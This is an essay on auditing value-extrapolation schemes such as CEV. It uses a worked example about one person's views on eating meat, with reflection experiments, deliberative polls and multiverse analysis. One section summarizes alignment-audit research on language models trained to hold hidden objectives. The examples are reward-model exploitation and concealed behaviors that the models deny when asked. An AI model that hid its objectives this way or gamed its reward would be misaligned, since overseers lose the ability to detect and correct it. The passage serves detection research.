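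Sobel also argues that if nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, as critics often complain, it would be very strange for someone who wanted to rig the answer to choose that idealization. The argument applies to builders too.

### When ignorance prevents favoritism

More generally, the argument is that builders can't steer toward a result they can't foresee. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky imagines two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants the other to program a number into an AI, but they can agree to have the AI work out the mass by sound reasoning from evidence. He adds that they can agree to this more easily before the AI has produced an answer.

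The argument works well for choices whose effects are unpredictable. Yudkowsky's example is a program's random seed, the number that starts off its random choices. The seed might change the fate of humanity, but nobody has a reason to fight over it because nobody knows which number favors whom.

A designer may not know whether Mara will eventually give up meat, but can be fairly sure that giving slaughterhouse footage less weight makes this less likely. If the designer makes thirty such choices, each tilting the result slightly in the direction she prefers, she can have a large effect without ever predicting the outcome.

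People also make general predictions about what extrapolation would produce. Yudkowsky tells vegans that they shouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. He reasons that most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group with strong objections should be able to prevent it. That may well be right, but a rancher who believes it has a reason to want strong minority objections to count for less.

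One remedy is for builders to follow the advice they would give a builder whose values they detest. Yudkowsky tests himself this way by imagining what he and a team of careful terrorist programmers would tell each other. Mara's designer would ask what rule she wants a cattle rancher to follow when he sets the weight on the footage. She surely wouldn't want him to lower it after seeing the verdict. But the two might agree on a rule because each expects it to help their own side. Yudkowsky's terrorists are happy to extrapolate everyone a fairly long way, since they assume wiser people would accept Islam.

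Ignorance also carries a risk, because builders who can't foresee a result can't foresee a disaster either. One proposal for resolving moral disagreement has different views negotiate like members of a parliament. In its original version, if the talks fail, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. A note added to Yudkowsky's article in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger in this rule. If 1% of members sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good, the others would give up almost everything to avoid a 1% chance of it. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

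Builders would be more likely to catch such a mistake if they looked at the output before acting on it, but looking would also let them steer the result. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build a CEV, peek at the future it would create, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They might conclude that the CEV has a bug. Mara's designer could avoid some of this temptation by testing her model on other people who have already done some of the reflecting themselves, since she has no reason to tune their answers.

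## Testing the model against people who have reflected

Mara's designer can check her forecasts of what people will think after a weekend of reflection, though not after fifty years of it. She could recruit a few hundred people who eat meat and feel uneasy about it, predict what each will say after the weekend, let them reflect, and compare their answers with her predictions. This would test her predictive assumptions, such as how much a slaughterhouse film changes people's views and how long the effect lasts.

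### Designing the test

The designer first gives someone outside the project a sealed file containing her forecast for each participant, her scoring rule and her rule for excluding people. Without the file, she could look harder for faults in the results she dislikes. Sealing forecasts before the event also matters when a language model makes them, because the model may have been trained on accounts of a well-known past experiment, in which case its "forecast" is partly memory.

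She then randomly assigns participants to different orders and presentations. Under the earlier update rule, with weight a on animal suffering and b on tradition, people who start at 0 end at a − b on average across the two orders, and the gap between the orders is 2ab. If the group that meets tradition first ends at +0.44 and the other at −0.04, then a is 0.6 and b is 0.4.

Two groups aren't enough to test the rule itself, because some pair of weights will fit most results of this kind. Adding a third group that only watches the film makes a test possible. Under the rule, this group should end at +0.6. If it ends at +0.3, no choice of weights will make the rule fit.

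The designer also needs a control group that answers the same questions on the same dates without deliberating. People's answers shift anyway, as they did over two weeks in Park and colleagues' study, and without a control group she might attribute some of that shift to reflection. She then asks everyone again months later to see which changes lasted.

Finally, she compares her model with the simplest possible forecast, that nobody changes their mind:

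skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of "no change")

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting no change for everyone scores 0. Suppose 80 of 100 participants keep their opinion and 20 move by 0.5 toward giving up meat. A model that predicts a move of 0.1 for everyone gets the average right but scores only 0.2. A model that correctly predicts ten of the twenty moves, and no change for everyone else, scores 0.5. The second model is much more useful for Mara, because her case requires a prediction about an individual.

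The scoring rule also affects the comparison. With absolute errors instead of squared ones, the first model does worse than "no change", with an average error of 0.16 compared with 0.10. The scoring rule therefore belongs in the sealed file.

None of the experiments below tested sealed forecasts in this way, but they do show what people did when offered a chance to reconsider, which is the harder half of the test to arrange.

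### When people break their own rules

Many psychological models predict that someone who notices a conflict between a principle and a choice will correct the choice. If Mara thinks causing needless suffering is wrong, such a model predicts that she will give up the roast. Economists have tested this prediction with gambles.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first looked at six axioms, or standard principles of rational choice, and decided whether to let each one make a choice for them. They then made 33 choices between lotteries. Whenever their choices broke an axiom they had selected, the researchers showed them the conflict. Participants could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or do neither, and any of these decisions could determine what they earned.

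Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time. They selected deliberately silly opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A", only about 10% of the time. But people who selected a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had preferred to choose for themselves.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
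|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant options: a rejected option shouldn't affect the choice between the others | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence: mixing the same lottery into both options shouldn't reverse the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance at every level of prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
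| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Across all six rules, participants were far more likely to change their choices to fit a rule than to give up the rule. That supports the prediction about Mara, but the differences between rules are large. Dominance was the most popular rule, selected by 90% of participants, but they changed their choices to fit it less often than they did for any other rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether people disliked what the rule required or failed to understand the conflict.

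An online version with 500 people, which tested only independence and its opposite, gives more reason for caution. When participants' choices broke independence, they changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. So these participants, who were probably less attentive than the students, changed their choices to fit a bad rule about as readily as a good one.

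People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence principle as to drop the principle, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. So a designer who counts every move toward a principle as insight will sometimes mistake confusion or deference for insight.

Later work suggests that the setup strongly influenced the result. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the silly rules and called the real ones "choice assistants". They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the lottery that dominance recommends pays nothing in a case where the other pays €30, and someone might reasonably want to avoid the regret of missing out on that money. Participants reviewed all their choices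 relevant to a rule together, whether or not they had broken it.

On average, each rule now attracted 61% of the 237 people in the main analysis. Among rule violations that participants' later behavior made clear how to interpret, about 70% were intentional, meaning that participants kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. The other 30% or so were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

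The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had chosen a rule and then broken it, while Herweg and colleagues included people who had never wanted the rule. But a designer who had read only the earlier study might easily have assumed that reflection makes people follow their principles.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the 2022 data and repeated the part about irrelevant options with 451 people. They found that people see violations of the irrelevant-options rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence of this for the other four rules. They suggest that people may not recognize a violation of a more demanding rule even when someone points it out.

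This makes some predictions about Mara safer than others. If she prefers lentils to pork and pork to beef, but picks beef over lentils, she will probably want to fix the inconsistency. It is much less clear that she will give up Sunday lunch when someone shows her that it conflicts with a principle, because she has a reason for breaking the principle.

### Consistent answers and stable ones

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, followed people for longer. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same decisions in several ways, for example as a two-stage gamble and as the equivalent one-stage gamble. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. As a placebo, they also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed.

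Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0% of their inconsistent answers to make them agree, but changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs, so the question alone doesn't seem to have caused the revisions. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that they showed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Some inconsistencies returned between the sessions, which suggests that the effect of a single round of reflection partly wears off.

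Students became no more likely to follow one principle, that a choice at a later stage shouldn't depend on whether you chose the path that led there. They broke it 13.9% of the time at first and 14.2% at the end. A psychological model in which reflection gradually removes every inconsistency would have wrongly predicted a decline.

Benjamin and colleagues also checked whether students gave the same answers in both sessions. Their answers matched 68.1% of the time before they reconsidered them and 72.2% afterward. For students who faced the same sums of money both times, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. Reflection removed well over half of the inconsistencies but made students only slightly more likely to give the same answers in both sessions. If Mara is like them, a consistent set of values at the end of one simulated year is little evidence that a second run would produce the same set.

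The students' reasons for revising also pose a problem for the view that reflection is discovery. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake, but in another 38.4% they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle. The designer of an extrapolation procedure has to decide whether the second kind of change reveals Mara's values or merely results from questioning her.

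### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polls are closer to arguing with one's family about meat than choosing between gambles is. The organizers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at home.

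Participants read briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked. They talked in moderated groups of about 13, questioned panels of experts, and filled in confidential questionnaires. They did not have to reach agreement. Of the 47 policy proposals they discussed, 26 had divided Republicans and Democrats sharply. On 20 of those, the parties' average positions moved closer together, in some cases because one party shifted by 40 percentage points. The control group's positions hardly changed.

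These results bear on Yudkowsky's clause about having "grown up farther together", which requires predicting how people influence one another. Many earlier studies suggested there would be more polarization, and Fishkin and colleagues admit that some of the results surprised them. They also report that when earlier deliberative polls tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A simulation that gives Mara things to read but no one to discuss them with may therefore leave out most of what would change her mind.

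Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 polarized questions into scores and found that participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four issues. This counts against any model in which reflection simply makes people more liberal or more conservative, an assumption a designer might make without noticing.

Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back toward their original opinions, and there was no lasting effect on policy views relative to the control group. Yet a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. The result comes from one event before one unusual election, so it needs replicating. If it replicates, a model that tracks only opinions will miss some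 of the most durable effects of deliberation.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think the fading undermines the poll, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. Others might say that a view that doesn't last through ten months of ordinary life was never a considered one. The follow-up survey shows what people thought on both dates, but a designer who treats the views from either date as the right ones is making a normative assumption.

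Language models have so far done poorly at reproducing such changes of mind, both in the South Korean deliberative poll and in Pohl and colleagues' experiment, but both comparisons used answers that people had already given. A better test would be fairly easy to run, since deliberative polls already survey people beforehand and often have a control group. Anyone with a model could submit forecasts after the first survey and before the participants meet.

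### How firm the psychology is

A designer who can't run her own tests might build the model from published findings instead. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2018), by Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron, proposes a systematic effort to identify and replicate the key results about human values in neuropsychology and related fields before AI designers rely on them.

The worry is well founded. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 published psychology studies. A statistically significant effect had appeared in 97% of the originals but appeared in only 36% of the repeats. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) note in *How can we make sound replication decisions?* that reports of replication crises in many fields have led to reforms, so newer work may be more reliable. But a psychological model would draw on many findings. If it depends on ten, each with an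 independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

Even a successful replication may not give the designer a reliable estimate of an effect's size. When Lee and Feldman repeated the study of politics and the true self, they confirmed the effect but found it to be much larger than the original study had. A psychologist cares mainly that the effect exists, but Mara's designer also needs to know its size, because a small change in the weight given to Mara's conscience can reverse the verdict.

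A forecast test partly avoids this problem, because it checks the whole model on new people. If the model includes a finding that doesn't hold up, its predictions should be less accurate wherever that finding matters. Another team would still need to repeat the test with different participants.

### From a weekend to fifty years

The choice-revision experiments lasted hours, and even with the second session or the follow-up surveys, these studies cover weeks or about a year. Apart from those in the Korean poll, the participants were mainly American and German, and many were students. No participant became more intelligent or edited their own motives, as people might in Yudkowsky's extrapolation, and no experiment on ordinary people can show what such a person would want.

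The setting can also determine the outcome. Benjamin and colleagues review several earlier attempts to help people reconsider. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed principles of choice with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices ended up consistent with the principles. Later researchers worried that he had steered the executives. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky instead gave people written arguments for and against the independence principle, and participants found the arguments against it more convincing. Each method reflects an opinion about how people should think things through. A designer who tests her model in moderated groups therefore learns only what Mara might conclude in that setting.

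Short tests are still useful because they can eliminate bad models, and many models are probably bad enough to fail. If a model can't predict what people will think after a weekend of discussion, its builder needs a good reason to trust its predictions about the next fifty years.

A designer who exempts her model of reflection from short tests has very little left to test it on, because there is no record of people reflecting under ideal conditions for decades. The model might still be right about where people end up, even if it is wrong about the first few days. Climate models can also describe the coming decades without predicting next week's weather, but scientists can check them against long records.

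A model can pass a short test and still be wrong about the long run. Suppose a film moves people by 0.40 on the day they see it and by 0.10 ten months later. In one model, the effect loses three-quarters of its strength every ten months, while in another, 0.08 is permanent and only the rest fades. Both fit the two measurements exactly. Now suppose Mara sees a similar film every year and the effects add up. She never gets above about 0.5 under the first model, but is completely convinced within fifteen years under the second.

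Another survey at twenty months would help to separate the two models, since the first predicts 0.025 and the second about 0.08. A designer has some justification for extending a model if it keeps predicting accurately over periods longer than those she used to build it. She could fit the model to one month of data, seal its forecasts for one year and five years, and leave the model unchanged in the meantime. She could also spend many years following people who are already rethinking their diet or religion. These people are unrepresentative because they chose to reflect, but some of them will have reflected for far longer than any experiment lasts.

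If the model's errors level off as the period grows, in several countries and under several ways of organizing the reflection, it is reasonable to trust the model somewhat beyond the last survey. If the errors keep growing, the designer can still estimate when the model's forecasts become no better than assuming no change, and have the system stop extrapolating at that point.

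## Auditing the assumptions that no observation can test

A designer can use surveys to measure how far slaughterhouse footage moves people and how long the effect lasts, but neither surveys nor an outside auditor can settle how much of that movement should count toward Mara's considered values. An auditor can still find out that somebody chose how much to count, whether Mara's verdict depends on that choice, and whether the builders knew the verdict when they made it. Social scientists have developed ways to answer such questions about their own work, because they also make many choices that their data do not determine.

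### A public register of choices

Builders could start by publishing a list of their choices, along with the options they rejected and their reasons. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose something similar for the basic rules that AI systems follow. Developers would publish each version of the rules with a rationale, and affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it. For Mara, four entries might look like this:

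| Choice | Option used | Option rejected | Builder's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the footage | 0.2 | 0.6 | Vivid images distort judgment |
| Order of considerations | Tradition first | Suffering first | Mara met tradition first in life |
| Source of the weight on conscience | Questionnaire | Her meals | She can explain her answers |
| Diary of her opinions | Kept | Not kept | People remember what they thought yesterday |

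An auditor can split each reason into a part that observation could test and a part it couldn't. Mara's relatives can confirm that she met the family's tradition first, but that doesn't show that her reflection should follow the same order. The auditor can also check whether the builder applies a reason consistently, for instance by asking why the builder discounts the footage for its vividness but not the family table.

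Many of the reasons will be weak. Short and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. An entry that records no particular reason is still useful, because it marks a choice that the auditor should try both ways.

A register can contain only the choices the builders know they made. If everyone on the team considers Mara's Sunday roast a lapse, nobody will list that as an assumption. The auditor can find some omissions by comparing the register with the code, since every number in a written theory should have an entry. This doesn't work for a language model, whose billions of numbers don't correspond to separate choices.

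### Running every defensible version

An auditor who has a register can rerun the procedure with the rejected options and see which conclusions change. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed a thorough form of it, *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers list the reasonable options at every step of preparing their data and run the analysis on every consistent combination.

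Steegen and colleagues demonstrated it on two studies from 2013 by Kristina Durante and colleagues. The studies had reported that the fertile days of the menstrual cycle made single women less religious and women in relationships more religious, with a similar split in politics. To get this result from the questionnaires, Durante and colleagues made several arbitrary decisions, such as which days to count as fertile and whether to count a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" as single. Steegen and colleagues took the alternatives from the same researchers' other papers where they could. This gave 120 versions of the first study's data and 210 of the second's.

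The first study's published result on religiosity had a p value of 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only 7 of the 120 versions fell below it. In the second study, 88 of the 210 versions did. The method also showed which decisions mattered most. For social attitudes, the result was nearly always significant when the ambiguous group counted as single, and almost never significant when it counted as in a relationship.

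For Mara, the two designers' weights for the footage and the two orders already make a small multiverse. Tradition still has a weight of 0.4, and a positive verdict means that she gives up meat.

| Weight on the footage | Suffering first | Tradition first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (insight) | −0.04 | +0.44 |
| 0.2 (manipulation) | −0.28 | −0.12 |

Three verdicts are negative, one is positive, and their mean is zero. An auditor who counted the verdicts would conclude that Mara should keep eating meat, and one who averaged them would conclude that she is indifferent. Neither conclusion is robust, because the answer depends on two choices. Mara gives up meat only if the footage gets its full weight and tradition comes first.

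The three cells out of four in which Mara keeps eating meat don't amount to a 75% chance that she would, because the versions in a multiverse are not random draws and may not be equally likely to be right. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, discuss the mistake of treating the share of versions as a probability, which earlier researchers named the "illusion of probability". On the alternative reading, any result that occurs in even one justified version counts as possible. Mara might then keep eating meat or stop, and the auditor should report that the procedure hasn't found an answer.

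### Who decides what is defensible

The table uses 0.6 and 0.2 because two designers happened to propose them, but an auditor can add other values and still be using the method correctly. Suppose an auditor who cares about animals adds a row for 0.8, because they think people usually underreact to suffering they can't see. That row gives +0.08 and +0.72, so three verdicts are positive and three negative, and the mean rises to +0.13. An auditor who distrusts documentaries might add a row for 0.1 instead. That row gives −0.34 and −0.26, so five of the six verdicts are negative and the mean falls to −0.10.

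Researchers have had disputes of this kind. As Rohrer and colleagues recount, Orben and Przybylski ran a multiverse-style analysis of three data sets in 2019 and concluded that any link between digital technology and teenagers' well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues rejected some of their analytic decisions, ran their own version on the same data, and found a substantial link between social media and poor well-being in girls.

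An auditor can partly avoid choosing the rows by reporting where the verdict changes. With a weight of 0.4 on tradition, Mara keeps eating meat in either order if the weight on the footage is below about 0.29, and gives it up in either order if that weight is above about 0.67. Between those values, the verdict depends on the order. Readers can then choose their own weight for the footage and see which verdict results. This is clearer than a count of verdicts, but it gets unwieldy when ten choices interact, and it covers only the choices that somebody thought to vary.

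Steegen and colleagues suggest shrinking a multiverse through better theory and measurement. A clearer question about relationships, for example, would have cut their 120 versions to 40. Builders could do the same with their predictive assumptions. If an experiment shows that keeping a diary doesn't make real people more stubborn, the auditor can drop the versions in which it does. But a better experiment won't remove either row of Mara's table, because the designers agree about how far the footage moves her.

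Some critics of multiverse analysis think much of the disagreement it finds comes from versions of the analysis that answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues describe a reanalysis in which Katrin Auspurg found that a 2025 multiverse analysis had greatly exaggerated the uncertainty in political science. Once she settled on one precise question, many of the versions that had produced much of the variation no longer made sense.

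Mara's two designers may also be answering different questions. One wants to know what she would think after fully taking in what the footage shows, and the other what she would think if nothing had distorted her judgment. A political scientist can pick one question and discard the versions that answer another. Here, picking the question is the normative assumption the auditor is looking for, so discarding versions would hide it. Rohrer and colleagues point out that mixing questions does no harm when the aim is to criticize a result. Criticism seems the right use of a multiverse for value extrapolation. A multiverse can show that a builder's confident verdict depends on a choice she never defended, but it can't calculate what Mara values.

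A more practical complaint is that hardly any verdict would survive. Suppose each version independently has a 95% chance of giving the same answer. The chance that they all agree is 44% with sixteen versions and 0.2% with 120. Real versions share most of their parts, so they would agree more often, but an auditor who keeps adding versions can still undermine almost any verdict. Requiring a written case for each version would help, as long as the auditor's additions face the same scrutiny as the builder's choices. Some verdicts should still survive, such as that Mara doesn't want animals to suffer for nothing. If few others do, the evidence settles little, and it is better to learn that before the system acts.

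### Rebuilding by rival teams

The auditor can vary only the choices that someone has noticed. To find the others, independent teams could build the procedure again from scratch.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*). The teams' estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly triple the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect toward more red cards for darker-skinned players and nine found none, although the teams had reviewed one another's methods before finishing. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, according to the Association for Psychological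 Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and their prior beliefs about the answer didn't explain the spread in results. So the spread need not reflect bias, and competent people who want the truth can still make different choices. Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl later argued that much of the spread came from teams answering slightly different questions. Results varied far less among analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

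*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a much broader test. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data behind one claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result to within 0.05 standard deviations. That standard is strict, and many of the other reanalyses may have come close, but differences about that small can change the sign of Mara's verdict.

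In Mara's case, an auditor could recruit two sets of teams. One set would receive the full register and try to reproduce the builder's verdict. If these teams followed every entry and reached a different verdict, the register must be missing something. The other set would receive only Mara's interviews and the instruction to predict what she would want on reflection. The spread of their answers would show how much that instruction leaves open.

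Rebuilding is less good at finding assumptions that every team shares. Suppose each team's verdict has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two teams have a correlation of ρ. The true variance of the average of n verdicts is:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

An auditor who looks only at how much the teams differ will see only the second part, σ²(1 − ρ)/n, because a shared error moves all the teams together. With ten teams and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance is 0.55σ² and the visible part is 0.05σ², so the auditor would underestimate the typical error by a factor of more than three. Adding teams makes the underestimate worse, since the visible part shrinks toward zero while the shared part stays the same.

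The teams might share many assumptions. If they all build on the same language model, they inherit its default opinions, and if they all come from the same few universities, they may agree about which of Mara's motives are embarrassing. Recruiting teams that disagree about meat, including some ranchers, would expose assumptions that divide vegetarians from ranchers, but not those that both groups take for granted, such as that a person should reach her considered values by thinking rather than by prayer.

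### Fixing the design before anyone sees the results

Each rival team may be tempted to adjust its design until the answer looks right. To prevent this, builders could deposit the complete design with an outsider before running it, much as they would seal their forecasts. The deposit would have to include the code, the random seeds, the number of runs and the rule for reaching a verdict from those runs. It would also need a rule for handling bugs, because builders will find real ones. One fair rule is to publish the results both with and without any correction made after the first run.

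Builders can also borrow *blind analysis*, in which researchers make their decisions on data whose labels have been temporarily removed. An outsider could toss a coin to decide whether to flip the sign of Mara's verdict, and keep the result secret. The designer could then check that the program runs and gives stable answers without knowing whether +0.44 means that Mara gives up meat. This would stop the designer from looking harder for bugs in results she dislikes. The method works only for numbers, since a transcript in which Mara apologizes to her grandmother for not eating meat would reveal the verdict.

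These precautions limit selection among results, but they don't make the chosen design any less arbitrary. Steegen and colleagues note that a design fixed in advance still tests only one combination of choices, so nobody learns what the others would have shown. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a comment on their paper, argues that stating a hypothesis in advance can itself drive researchers to construct the data that support it. Mara's designer can commit in advance to a weight of 0.6 for the footage while knowing which way it tilts the verdict. She may also have already tried the design on someone very similar to Mara.

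A better commitment would cover the whole set of versions and a rule for what to do when they disagree. If the builder has promised to act only if all sixteen versions agree, she gains little by preferring one of them. She could still influence which versions are in the set, so rivals should be able to add their own before she seals it.

### Auditing a learned model

When the psychological model is a language model, much of the design consists of tendencies nobody chose, so depositing the design in advance doesn't reveal its assumptions. Researchers have begun to test whether outsiders can find hidden tendencies through *alignment audits*, which are investigations into whether a model has objectives its developers don't want.

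In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, such as by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model went on to exploit other errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

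Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only converse with the model did not. Access therefore matters at least as much as skill, and outside auditors of a commercial system would often be able only to converse with it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a larger scale, with 56 purpose-built models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as deferring to users too readily or opposing the regulation of AI. The models don't admit to these behaviors when asked directly. An automated investigator could uncover many of them, but its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Some tools that did well when tested alone failed to help the investigator, so a good score for a single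 tool is weak evidence of how well a whole audit will go.

These results are encouraging for anyone worried about sabotage, but less so for hidden priors, because a planted objective is much easier to find than a hidden prior. The researchers know what they planted, so they can score the auditors and improve the tools. Auditors can search the training data for examples that teach the behavior. The behavior also looks odd once someone notices it, like chocolate in a savory recipe.

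An auditor has none of these advantages when nobody planted the assumption. If a stand-in for Mara treats her guilt about pigs as wisdom and her love of Sundays as habit, it may have learned to do so from millions of sentences, none of them suspicious. There is no earlier copy of the model without the assumption to compare it with. An auditor who shares the assumption will find the transcripts sensible. Even an auditor who notices it can't score it as an error, because no answer key shows how Mara's motives should compare.

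Audits can still make such an assumption visible. The auditor could show the stand-in a film about a slaughterhouse and an equally long film about family meals, resetting it to the same opinion before each. If the first film shifts that opinion by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, the model gives the slaughterhouse three times the weight, and the builder can enter that in the register and defend it. The auditor could repeat the test with a stand-in for someone raised vegetarian who has come to love a meat-eating family. If the model classifies her change of heart as a lapse and Mara's as a discovery, the classification probably depends on the diets rather than the people. These tests depend on the auditor's view of which films and lives are comparable, but others can see and dispute that view.

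### The Last Judge

All these methods examine the procedure, whereas Yudkowsky's Last Judge would examine the result. Builders would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the future the system would create and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a judge is necessary, and he thinks setting one up safely would be difficult. But his general rule is not to trust any part of a system until he has seen it work better than he does.

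He worries that a present-day judge would veto the wrong things. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Some would be glad to see that slavery had ended, but he expects that even most abolitionists would recoil at interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He is certain that something about a good future would horrify us too, because people's morals will have improved in ways we can't yet appreciate.

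Suppose that 80 of every 100 proposed futures would be good. The judge stops 18 of the 20 bad ones, but also stops 24 of the good ones because they are shocking. Of the 58 futures that pass, only 2 are bad, so the share of bad futures falls from 20% to about 3%. But more than half of the 42 stopped futures would have been good, and those are probably the ones that depart furthest from present morality. If the builders keep redesigning the system until the judge approves, they will tend to end up with the judge's values, which is another reason for Yudkowsky's limit on the number of tries.

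Some cases would be hard for anyone to judge. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a future civilization lets infants develop according to their own present wishes, so they never grow into ordinary human adults. The judge sees weeping parents and reads scholarly justifications, then has to decide whether to shut everything down. Yudkowsky writes that if he answered ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

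He presents the veto mainly as a danger to moral progress. A judge may be even less useful against hidden priors that preserve the status quo. Suppose someone in 1800 had built a system that assumed slaveholders could hardly be persuaded of anything. It might have proposed a future with slavery, and many judges of the time would have seen nothing alarming. Likewise, if the system discounts slaughterhouse footage and Mara keeps eating meat as a result, her life goes on as before, so nobody has a reason to veto the outcome.

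Builders could show the judge the register and the other versions' results along with the proposed future. A judge who saw that equally defensible designs had Mara give up meat would have grounds to stop a confident system. Showing these results also gives the judge more power, since a judge who knows the alternatives can keep rejecting proposals until the preferred one comes up.

### Constraints that an auditor can check

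Kazeev and Phan would avoid most of this by not relying on extrapolation. They want developers to train AI systems to be competent, within constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Each constraint has a standard outside anyone's preferences. An auditor can compare a system's factual claims with the facts, and its forecasts with what happens. To test honesty, the auditor can rephrase a question in many ways and check whether the system's stated confidence follows its internal probabilities or the user's approval. The standard for lawfulness is whether rules apply predictably and to everyone, so a system should not help someone arrange a bribe even where bribery is normal.

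The system may not violate the constraints, however good the outcome would be. In Kazeev and Phan's example, a system learns that patients stick to a treatment more reliably when someone exaggerates its benefits. If it were judged only on outcomes, it would learn to exaggerate. Under their proposal, the system may choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but it may not lie, and it declines to answer if no permissible answer exists.

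They compare their proposal with CEV. CEV's phrases "knew more" and "thought faster" already presuppose accuracy and competence, so the half of the proposal covering those traits makes part of CEV explicit and testable today. The other half, honesty and lawfulness, differs from CEV because extrapolated humanity might approve of some kindly deception. A system following CEV would then deceive people, while theirs would not.

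Such a system would tell Mara truthfully how common the worst farms are, and it wouldn't hide the slaughterhouse to spare her feelings. It would probably present the range of reasonable views on whether she should give up meat, since Kazeev and Phan want systems to do this wherever no outside standard makes one side clearly correct. Nobody would have to decide how much weight to give her conscience. This looks like the safer design for an assistant whose advice the real Mara can ignore.

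It also gives up much of what extrapolation was for. An accurate and honest system in 1800 would have corrected many false beliefs about enslaved people, but it wouldn't have told anyone what they would come to think of slavery. Lawfulness raises a harder problem, because a strictly lawful system would have refused to assist Huckleberry Finn when he broke the law to help Jim. Kazeev and Phan say that respect for predictable rules doesn't require obedience to every statute. But someone then has to decide which statutes are unjust, and no outside standard settles that.

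The other constraints also require some judgment. Competence means achieving the user's goal, which doesn't help when Mara's goal is itself disputed. Kazeev and Phan accept that the honesty standard can't be absolute, because people would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch. They would let the assistant write the pitch but not invent a testimonial. Some critics call the whole list a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan concede that preferring outside standards comes from a particular tradition, but reply that accuracy can still be checked against reality in a way that views about gender roles cannot.

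Builders could keep extrapolation and apply the constraints to Mara's simulated reflection. An auditor could show the footage to real viewers, ask them what share of farms look like that, and compare their answers with farm statistics. If the viewers greatly overestimate the share, both designers have a reason to change the film, whichever verdict they hope for. Even once the film leaves people with accurate beliefs, the designers may still disagree about its weight, with one wanting 0.6 and the other 0.2.
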